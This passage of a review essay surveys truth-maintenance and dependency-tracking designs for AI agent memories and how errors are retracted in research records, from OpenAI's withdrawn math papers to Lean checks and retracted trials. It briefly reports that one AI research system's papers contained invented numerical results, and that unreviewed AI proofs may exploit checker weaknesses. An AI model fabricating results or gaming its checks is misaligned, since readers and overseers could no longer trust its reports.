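| Reversible action | Logs an obligation to undo it |
| Irreversible action | Logs it as an effect that nobody can undo |

This division makes sense for most records, since a summary can lose one source and still be useful, but it is too coarse for beliefs. If the agent retracted A in the example log, MemTX would permanently revoke R4 even though D still supports it, and the agent would have to store R4 again as a new belief.

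Li and colleagues had a program explore every state the protocol can reach in ten steps with four records, three simultaneous transactions and a reduced set of record types. It examined about 5.5 million states and found no violation of the rules for blocking actions and completing cascades. The checking also exposed a bug in which cancelling a transaction failed to retract some dependent records. The results are good evidence that the code follows the protocol in small cases. But the rule about cascades requires only that every dependent record become inactive, so a memory that revoked everything would satisfy it.

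The main behavioural test had 90 cases. Sixty contained a trap, such as a polluted tool result, and 30 were ordinary tasks, so a system that refused everything would score badly. A harder set of 56 cases combined several traps. The table compares MemTX with whichever of eight alternatives did best for each model.

| Model | Main set: MemTX | Main set: best alternative | Hard set: MemTX | Hard set: best alternative |
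|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX and one alternative were statistically tied on the main set. In 24 separate refund episodes, however, MemTX caused no wrong refunds with any model, while that alternative caused harm in a quarter of the episodes.

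The hard set favours MemTX because Li and colleagues designed each family of cases to need one part of the protocol, so a system without that part can't pass. The scores therefore indicate that the parts work, but not how often agents would need them in real work.

Two of the failures are more informative for a research system. In one family of cases, the agent copied private material into a shared summary without declaring its source. Every system failed all of these cases with every model, because MemTX can't follow a link that the agent never declared. In another family, MemTX correctly refused an outdated claim, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction, where it no longer counted as late. A research agent could bring back a retracted conclusion the same way.

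### Marking claims without deleting them

PACMI, a system that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe as truth maintenance for text memories, keeps retracted entries but changes their status. There are four states:

- Active entries can support current reasoning.
- Entries that need verification depend on something that has changed.
- Historical entries are mainly for questions about the past.
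- Superseded entries state an old value that newer evidence has replaced.

"Needs verification" is the mark that R5 lacked under Belnap's four values.

The test had 100 cases, each with six memories, one new fact and three questions. PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. When Wang and colleagues turned off the cascade, so that only the directly contradicted entry changed status, errors rose to 11 (p = 0.0574, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). With these error counts, their statistical test gives that p-value only if the two versions missed different questions, so part of the difference may be chance variation in how the model worded its answers.

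The cascade could add little because the model saw up to five entries at a time, and the new fact was among them 98.7% of the time, so the model could usually work out the consequences itself. With thousands of entries, search would miss the new fact more often, and the cascade would probably matter more. The people who built the test gave PACMI its dependency links.

The evidence for keeping old entries is clearer. A version that let a language model rewrite memories in place correctly answered 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI correctly answered all of them. A research agent may also need its old claims to find work it did while it still believed them.

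### Who supplies the dependency links

MemoRepair takes complete dependency links as given, MemTX relies on the agent to declare them, and PACMI gets them from annotators. Notes written in ordinary language rarely state these links systematically, so a research system would have to extract most of them from text. The main design choice is when to extract them.

#### Recording links when the agent reaches a conclusion

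Tether, the system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, has a language model record what each verdict depends on when storing it. The evidence for these links is usually in view then and may never be again. Later, an ordinary program follows the links through the whole store. If anything a verdict depends on has failed, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and checks it again.

The tests of Tether used simulated worlds, including research pipelines in which papers depend on analyses and analyses depend on datasets. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the objects whose fault lay further up the chain, compared with 62% without links. It also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. When the agent was shown the upstream entries and left to reason about them itself, it published 2.6%, which supports having a program follow the links.

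In those tests, the user stated each dependency in the same session as the verdict, and Tether recorded 2,574 of 2,578 links. Wang and colleagues then moved some dependencies into separate sessions.

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Faulty objects published with Tether | Without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| One verification session earlier | 84% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
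| Two verification sessions later | 66% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

The agent published 40 of the 81 faulty objects whose chain of links had a gap, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete. A spurious link led only to an extra check. Recording every doubtful link may be reasonable when checks are instant and always correct, as they were in these tests, but in research an extra check might take a month of experiments.

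Links also don't help if the failure is never recorded. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B maintained the memory, it didn't record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, and the agent published 30% of the objects that had a fault further up the chain.

#### Testing whether a link is real

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which looks for links between entries already in memory. It first proposes pairs that might be connected, for instance because they concern the same task. A language model then judges whether the second entry in each pair would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the second entry would no longer hold, and weak if it has other support or its status would become unclear.

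With this test, StateGraph scored 79.5 out of 100 on 50 cases for identifying which other entries a change affected, using a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Without it, the score fell to 65.9, and the share of entries wrongly invalidated rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. The links themselves were much less accurate, scoring 61.7 on the same kind of measure. The first step missed more than a third of the true links, and no later test can recover them.

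R4 also illustrates a flaw in the distinction between strict and weak links. R4 survives the loss of either R1 or D, so both links are weak. If the agent later loses both, StateGraph marks R4 as uncertain but doesn't pass the change on, because only strict links carry a cascade further. Anything the agent had built on R4 would keep its status. An assumption-based TMS avoids this by storing both sets of premises, each of which is enough to support R4.

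The evidence is also thin. Wang and colleagues wrote the 50 cases themselves and did not record how many times they ran each test. Their human annotators agreed only moderately on which type of dependency a link was, with a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This disagreement also limits how reliable a model's labels can be.

#### Working out dependencies later

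TRACE runs when an agent returns to a project that others have changed in the meantime. It first scans for events that may have undermined something the agent remembers, then judges each suspected pair of event and memory. TRACE does part of the inference before the model answers, while STALE leaves all of it to the model as it answers.

Xiong and colleagues adapted the STALE scenarios in which a change to one thing undermines a belief about another. TRACE scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, 54.4% with DeepSeek and 88.8% with Gemini. Their version of MemTX scored 30.0%, 26.9% and 62.3% with the same models, probably because these scenarios contain no declared links for it to follow. The spread between models suggests that the quality of the inference depends heavily on the model.

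Inferring earlier which memories are affected can work better still. CUPMem, a prototype from the STALE project, does this whenever new information arrives. It scored 80.6% on a subset of the scenarios, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE. On another test, in which updates explicitly replaced old facts, TRACE did not consistently help.

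If TRACE misses a dependency, the agent acts on an outdated entry, and if it infers a dependency that doesn't exist, the agent loses a valid entry. Stored links can have the same errors, but a person can inspect a stored link and only has to correct it once. For a research record, it seems best to store links as the agent works and later use inference to look for any the agent missed.

### Rebuilding a conclusion correctly

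Repairing an outdated conclusion requires both detecting it and replacing it with a correct one. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these two steps separately, using values that a model had derived from a simulated person's records. For example, an "important contact" might be anyone with at least a certain number of recent meetings. After the person changed such definitions, a memory that detected none of the changes gave the right value 7.5% of the time. Another detected nearly all of them and had a model derive the values again, but it gave the right value 6.7% of the time.

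The four small open-weight models in the study rederived at most 25% of these values correctly, while exact recomputation got at least 91% right. Having the model write a program for each definition closed most of the gap. A stronger Claude model, however, was nearly as accurate as exact recomputation when it could see all the relevant records. A research agent should still save the code behind a result wherever it can, so that it can repair the result by rerunning the code.

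The study also found a kind of dependency that citations don't record. Suppose the model lists Ana as the only important contact and cites the meetings that qualified her. If Ben later has enough meetings to qualify, the list is out of date, although none of the cited records has changed. The list depended on no one else qualifying, which Doyle's system could express with an out-list. Many research claims, such as "this is the best known bound" or "no experiment contradicts this", also depend on the absence of something.

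### Which AGM postulates an agent memory has met

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, tries to give an agent memory, Kumiho, a foundation in AGM theory. Kumiho keeps every version of an entry and uses a movable tag to show which one is active. Park proves that its revisions satisfy success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality (K*2 to K*6 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates*). Park also proves that Kumiho satisfies relevance and core-retainment, which limit what the memory may delete, and rejects the recovery postulate.

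The result does not cover closure, which no finite store could satisfy, or the two postulates about conjunctions. Without those two, the memory's choices are not guaranteed to follow a single ranking of its claims. Because the memory provably satisfies the success postulate, it always keeps the newest claim when claims conflict, a policy that MemTX deliberately avoids.

A more serious limit is that the proof covers only a very simple logic of ground triples, which are statements such as "sample 1, has purity, 98%". Such statements rarely imply one another, so giving one up usually just means deleting it. Suppose A and R1 are both triples. R1 plays no part in implying A, so under the relevance postulate the memory can't delete R1 when it gives up A. Contraction therefore keeps R1 even though it depends on A, and any cascade has to be a separate operation that the postulates don't cover.

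### From small test worlds to long research projects

The proofs and purpose-built tests show that if a system has recorded every dependency and someone has identified the faulty entry, a simple program can find and withdraw everything that depended on it, however large the record is. The controlled tests show that particular components are needed, since the same system fails on certain cases without them.

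Both conditions are hard to meet in research. The share of links that Tether recorded fell to 66% when a dependency arrived two verification sessions after the verdict, and a research agent may discover months later that two results are connected. The tests also identify the failed entry or provide a reliable way to check it, whereas in a real contradiction there are often several entries that could be wrong.

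Most of the tests also come from the people who built the system under test, and these groups overlap. Yiqi Wang is the first author of the PACMI, Tether and StateGraph papers and a co-author of the MemTX paper, so agreement among the four papers is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the reliability of dependency tracking across memory systems as an open question.

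A more informative test would let an agent work on a real problem for several weeks and record for itself which results depend on which. The experimenters would then change one early result and rerun all the later work from scratch. They would compare the conclusions that changed with those the memory had withdrawn, to find the errors it missed and the sound results it withdrew unnecessarily.

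## What happened to errors in real research records

Real research records show how people and AI systems deal with errors that nobody planted and that they have to find for themselves. In one well-documented case from mathematics, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error.

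### A sign error and three withdrawn papers

Retraction Watch reported that, according to OpenAI's announcement, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. A sign error, which means writing plus for minus or the reverse, can invalidate a proof that needs two terms to cancel. The terms x and −x add up to zero, but if the second term is really x, the sum is 2x, and every later step that relied on the zero loses its justification. Other proofs remain valid despite a sign error, for instance when only the size of the term matters.

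The title of one of the withdrawn manuscripts stated that Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds are algebraic. These classes are features of certain eight-dimensional spaces, and "algebraic" means roughly that they come from shapes defined by polynomial equations.

The theorem may still be true even though its proof was withdrawn. It is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, so it is true if the conjecture is. In AGM terms, OpenAI had reason to contract its record by removing the theorem, but not to revise it by adding the theorem's negation, because losing the proof gave it no argument that the theorem is false. The same goes for the results of the other two papers, and a repaired construction could restore them.

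OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI reportedly updated citations in 13 manuscripts too, though their results may not have depended on anything that had changed. A spokesperson said that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair.

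The case shows that in a real record, a retraction can reach dependent results within a day. It helped that one company controlled all three papers, that the two dependent papers used an identifiable construction, and that outsiders had had almost no time to build on any of them. A year later, the same error might have been much harder to clear up. The clarifications suggest that some manuscripts hadn't originally stated clearly what they relied on, so anyone who traced an error through the stated links alone could have missed a dependent paper.

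The first day's checks found three faulty papers out of 722, or 0.4%, but the case provides very little evidence about errors that nobody has found. If those checks caught, hypothetically, only one in every 20 faulty papers, the collection contained about 60.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, notes that none of the three withdrawn papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. About 45% of the 722 did, leaving roughly 400 without. In its notes on the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues". Five weeks after the release, Xena still mentioned only the three withdrawals. That is mildly reassuring, but checking such papers takes specialists. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten earlier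 research problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Outsiders also can see little of the work behind the papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems but published summaries of its reasoning for only ten results. Readers can see what a manuscript cites but usually can't tell which failed attempts or discarded lemmas influenced it.

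Errors in human mathematics can last much longer. In 2022 the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published *Stable Adams Conjecture and Higher Associative Structures*, in which Bhattacharya and Kitchloo presented a proof of the stable Adams conjecture and tried to correct an earlier faulty one. They later retracted the paper. In the retraction notice, they explain that they had relied on reversing a certain map between two structures. The map has an inverse, but not one that respects the relations between the objects involved, and their later constructions needed those relations. The notice is a good model for a research system because it identifies both the step that failed and the work that depended on it.

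Quanta, a science magazine, describes a mistake that lasted even longer. An influential 1996 paper asserted that a certain mathematical object could not exist, but an AI system has now found the object, and the paper is thought to be wrong. The paper was arguably one reason mathematicians had struggled to find it. Tracing citations would not reveal the searches the paper may have discouraged, because people who decided not to look had nothing to publish.

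### How a proof assistant contains errors

Proof assistants such as Lean check a mathematical argument down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians have used Lean to build a shared library, mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Anyone can use its theorems to prove others, so mathlib is a record that builds on its own results. It is much larger than any agent memory in the experiments described so far.

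Lean's main protection is its kernel, a program that must accept every proof before the theorem counts as proved. The kernel would have rejected a faithful Lean version of the withdrawn argument at the step with the wrong sign, so the dependent papers could not have used its conclusion as a proved theorem.

Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and carry on. Lean then treats the missing part as an axiom, a claim accepted without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that a later theorem can get the double check mark that indicates a proof even if it relies on an earlier theorem that contains a "sorry". The gap does show up in Lean's list of the axioms the later theorem depends on. If that list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, neither the theorem nor anything it uses has a gap of this kind.

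This list keeps the warning about R2, which Belnap's four values lost after one step. If someone writes the example log in Lean, with A, B, C and D as axioms and R1 to R5 as theorems, the list for R5 will contain all four axioms, however many steps separate R5 from them.

For R4, the list depends on which proof Lean has stored. If that proof uses R1, the list contains A and B but not D. An assumption-based TMS would store both derivations. In Lean, deleting A would make the proof of R4 fail until somebody replaced it with the proof from D. Lean therefore handles the first half of a retraction well, because proofs that used a deleted claim no longer compile, but it doesn't automatically search for other support.

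Lean uses classical logic, so adding O as a fifth axiom would make every statement provable. But the contradiction requires A, B, C and O together, so a theorem whose axiom list lacks any of these four can't have been proved from it. R3's list contains only B and D, so R3 does follow from those two axioms, though B may turn out to be false.

The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks for proofs that nobody has reviewed. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones because both may exploit weaknesses in the system.

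| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Double check mark | The kernel accepted this theorem's proof, given what the file and its imports contain. |
| List of axioms | Nothing behind the theorem contains a gap or an unexpected assumption. |
| lean4checker | Replaying the stored proofs catches some that never went through the kernel. |
| Comparator | The theorem matches a statement written separately in advance, and several independent kernels can check the proof. |

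Even the strongest check depends on the software being correct. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept an invalid proof. Checking proofs with several kernels reduces this risk, because an invalid proof would pass only if every kernel had a flaw that let it through.

Checking a formal proof can also require a large computer. Hales reports that an AI system from Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. When the company asked Xena's author to look at the code, the author's own computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If few people have the hardware to repeat a check, most readers will have to trust a report that it succeeded.

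### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of a plausible attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false. When a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are zero. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no valid proof of it will compile.

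A false statement of this kind does little harm when someone tries to prove it, because the attempt fails. It is more dangerous as an assumption. Mathematicians often prove results of the form "if this conjecture holds, then q". If the formal version of the conjecture is false, the proof will compile whatever q is.

Misstatements that happen to be true are harder to catch. Suppose a definition of "special number" accidentally sets conditions that no number can meet. Then "every special number is even" and "every special number is odd" both have valid proofs. They don't contradict each other, because there are no special numbers, so a system that waits for a contradiction won't detect the faulty definition. A simple precaution is to require at least one example of everything the system defines.

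The OpenAI release contains a milder mismatch. Xena examined the 290 results that came with Lean code and found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and these are not known errors. Still, a research system that recorded every result with Lean code as having its main theorem checked would be wrong about roughly 13% of these results.

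Checking the statement can itself be a large job. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in mathlib. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in that classification.

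Xena describes Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. This is reasonable, because most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false and so unprovable. But a mistake could also make the theorem easier to prove, for example by letting one of the listed groups include too much. The statement of the Hodge conjecture will lack even this evidence until someone has a proof to test it with.

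A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give several examples of AI systems mistranslating mathematics into Lean. One concerns OpenAI's proof that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

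If the Lean statement is right, any valid proof of it establishes the theorem, even one that differs from the written proof. But someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the written version can't assume Lean checked it, because the Lean proof may never have used that lemma. A record should therefore label individual formal statements as "checked", not whole papers.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The difficulty comes from resolving ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing. Their theorem rules out a method that works for every possible text, but it doesn't determine how often a good system mistranslates the papers people write. A system could also ask the author what an ambiguous sentence means.

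Even without formal proofs, researchers can record what they claim separately from how well someone has checked it. Corneli (2026) did this in *A First Proof Sprint* for AI-written attempts at ten research problems. A ledger recorded each problem's mathematical status separately from its validation status, so an agent reading it can tell whether a proof is only believed to be complete or has been verified. Diagrams of which claims depended on which helped to locate gaps.

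### Agents that accumulate experimental findings

Experimental research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. A program can confirm that code ran and produced a certain number, but not that the experiment measured what the researcher intended. An agent that builds on its own experiments therefore has to expect to retract some of its results.

DeepScientist and EvoScientist both save their findings to guide later research. *DeepScientist* (2025) reports that the system had generated about 5,000 ideas and tested roughly 1,100 of them. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes three agents. One proposes ideas, another writes code and runs experiments, and the third updates two memories after each project. The first memory holds promising and failed research directions, and the second holds reusable strategies for running experiments. The first two agents consult these memories before they start work on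 a user's new goal.

In a June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found that neither system had been shown to correct the results derived from a finding when that finding is retracted. This doesn't prove that either system fails, but a benchmark they cite gives little reason for optimism. In that benchmark, by Jung and colleagues, current memory systems scored only 3% on tasks that required a change to carry over to dependent entries.

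A full test would also have to cover work that a system skipped because of an error, since a cascade can't retract work that was never done. If a bug makes a good method perform badly, EvoScientist may store the method as a failed direction and skip it in several projects before anyone finds the bug.

The memories also consist of summaries. If a summary combines ten experiments and one turns out to be faulty, the system must be able to identify which of its statements used that experiment. Ding and colleagues cite Kwon's finding that a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source did worse than an empty memory, because nothing could correct the conclusion. Storing the source first solved the problem in that study.

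Keeping the entire history isn't a good alternative. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study natural hazards and other Earth systems, compared several ways of storing an agent's past tool outputs. Keeping a long but limited history scored 13.66 points higher than heavy summarising and 5.27 points higher than keeping everything. According to the paper, a full history leaves rejected hypotheses and replaced numbers next to current ones, so they can turn up again in later calculations. The scores don't isolate that cause, since a longer context can lower accuracy in other ways. It is still sensible for the agent to work from a short ledger of active claims, with their sources and unresolved conflicts, and to keep replaced values in an archive.

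Some claims in agent-written papers never had any support. In 2025, Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated Sakana's AI Scientist, an early system for writing machine-learning papers. Coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail, and its papers contained some invented numerical results. The 42% is probably out of date, since current systems use much stronger models. Invented numbers are a special problem for retraction because there is no faulty premise to trace them back to. A system can catch them only by refusing to store a result without a link to the run that produced it.

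*StatefulDiscovery* (2026) proposes a control of this sort, in which the status of the evidence determines what the agent may claim and what it investigates next. According to the paper, other systems can coordinate or audit research but do not by themselves specify how evidence should govern these decisions.

### Repeated claims that look like confirmation

Errors can also spread from one AI system to another. Suppose an agent publishes a false result. A second agent includes the result in a review, and a third reads both documents and treats them as two independent sources. If the first agent later reads the review, it will appear to confirm the original mistake. A truth maintenance system rules out this kind of circular support when it holds all the links, but here the links are spread across several records and no single system has them all.

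Counting repeated reports as independent evidence can make a claim seem more certain than it is. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each source's verdict is correct 90% of the time. One favourable report raises the chance to 90%, and a second, independent one raises it to 98.8%. But if the second source only repeats the first, the chance stays at 90%, and ten more repetitions would not change it.

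It is unclear how often AI systems make this mistake in practice. The argument depends only on systems reading one another's outputs without tracing where the claims came from, which seems likely as AI produces more research papers. Releases on the scale of OpenAI's could provide a lot of such material. AI-written papers can still give an agent useful evidence, for example when a second system reruns an experiment or finds a different proof. That second system adds less evidence if it uses the same underlying model as the first, because their errors are correlated.

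The agent can avoid this by counting original sources instead of documents. If the record stores what each report relied on, the agent can trace the paper and the review to the same experiment and treat them as one source. The same links would also help it find the remaining copies of the claim after a retraction.

### How human science handles retracted papers

Human researchers have been building on one another's mistakes for much longer than AI systems have, and their citations are a public record of it. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider studied 7,813 retracted papers in biomedicine and found 13,252 passages that cited one of them after its retraction. Only 722 of these passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

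A paper can cite a retracted study without depending on it. It may mention the study as background or borrow a definition from it, and its conclusion would stand if that sentence were deleted. In the example log, a "see also R2" note in R3 would not make R3 depend on R2. The 5.4% is good evidence that authors don't know or don't mention that a paper has been retracted, but it doesn't measure how many of their conclusions are wrong.

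Meta-analyses allow a more direct test. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate, so a researcher can remove a retracted trial and recalculate the estimate. In the VITALITY study (*BMJ*, 2025), Chang Xu and colleagues did this for 3,902 meta-analyses that included retracted trials.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect | 8.4% |
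| Whether the effect was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

All of these estimates used the retracted data, but most of the conclusions still held without it because other trials also supported them. R4 still holds without A for the same reason. A system would therefore lose many sound conclusions if it discarded every meta-analysis with a retracted trial, but it would keep hundreds of misleading ones if it discarded none.

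Xu and colleagues found that 68 reviews with seriously distorted conclusions had contributed evidence to 157 clinical guidelines. A guideline can depend on a retracted trial through such a review without citing the trial, so a search for direct citations would miss the connection.

Telling authors that they have cited a retracted trial helps less than one might hope. Alison Avenell and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2022, of 88 systematic reviews and guidelines that together cited 27 retracted clinical trials. They judged that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the 88. They then sent up to three emails about each publication, varying whether they wrote to one author or several and whether they included the journal's editor.

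Authors replied for 51% of the publications they were contacted about. Writing to three authors instead of one made a reply more likely, but including the editor made no clear difference. Replies were no more common when the retraction probably changed the findings. A year later, notices had appeared for only nine publications.

Most of the publications in this trial went uncorrected, even though somebody had already found the faulty premise, identified the work that depended on it and told the people responsible for that work. OpenAI acted within a day partly because it controlled all three papers, whereas a journal has to persuade authors who may have moved on and gain little from correcting an old paper.

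When the dependent results are in its own record, an AI research system is in a situation closer to OpenAI's, because it can change their status without an author's permission. Avenell and colleagues recommend marking publications that cite retracted work until their authors have resolved the concerns. PACMI's "needs verification" status could serve the same purpose in a research system.
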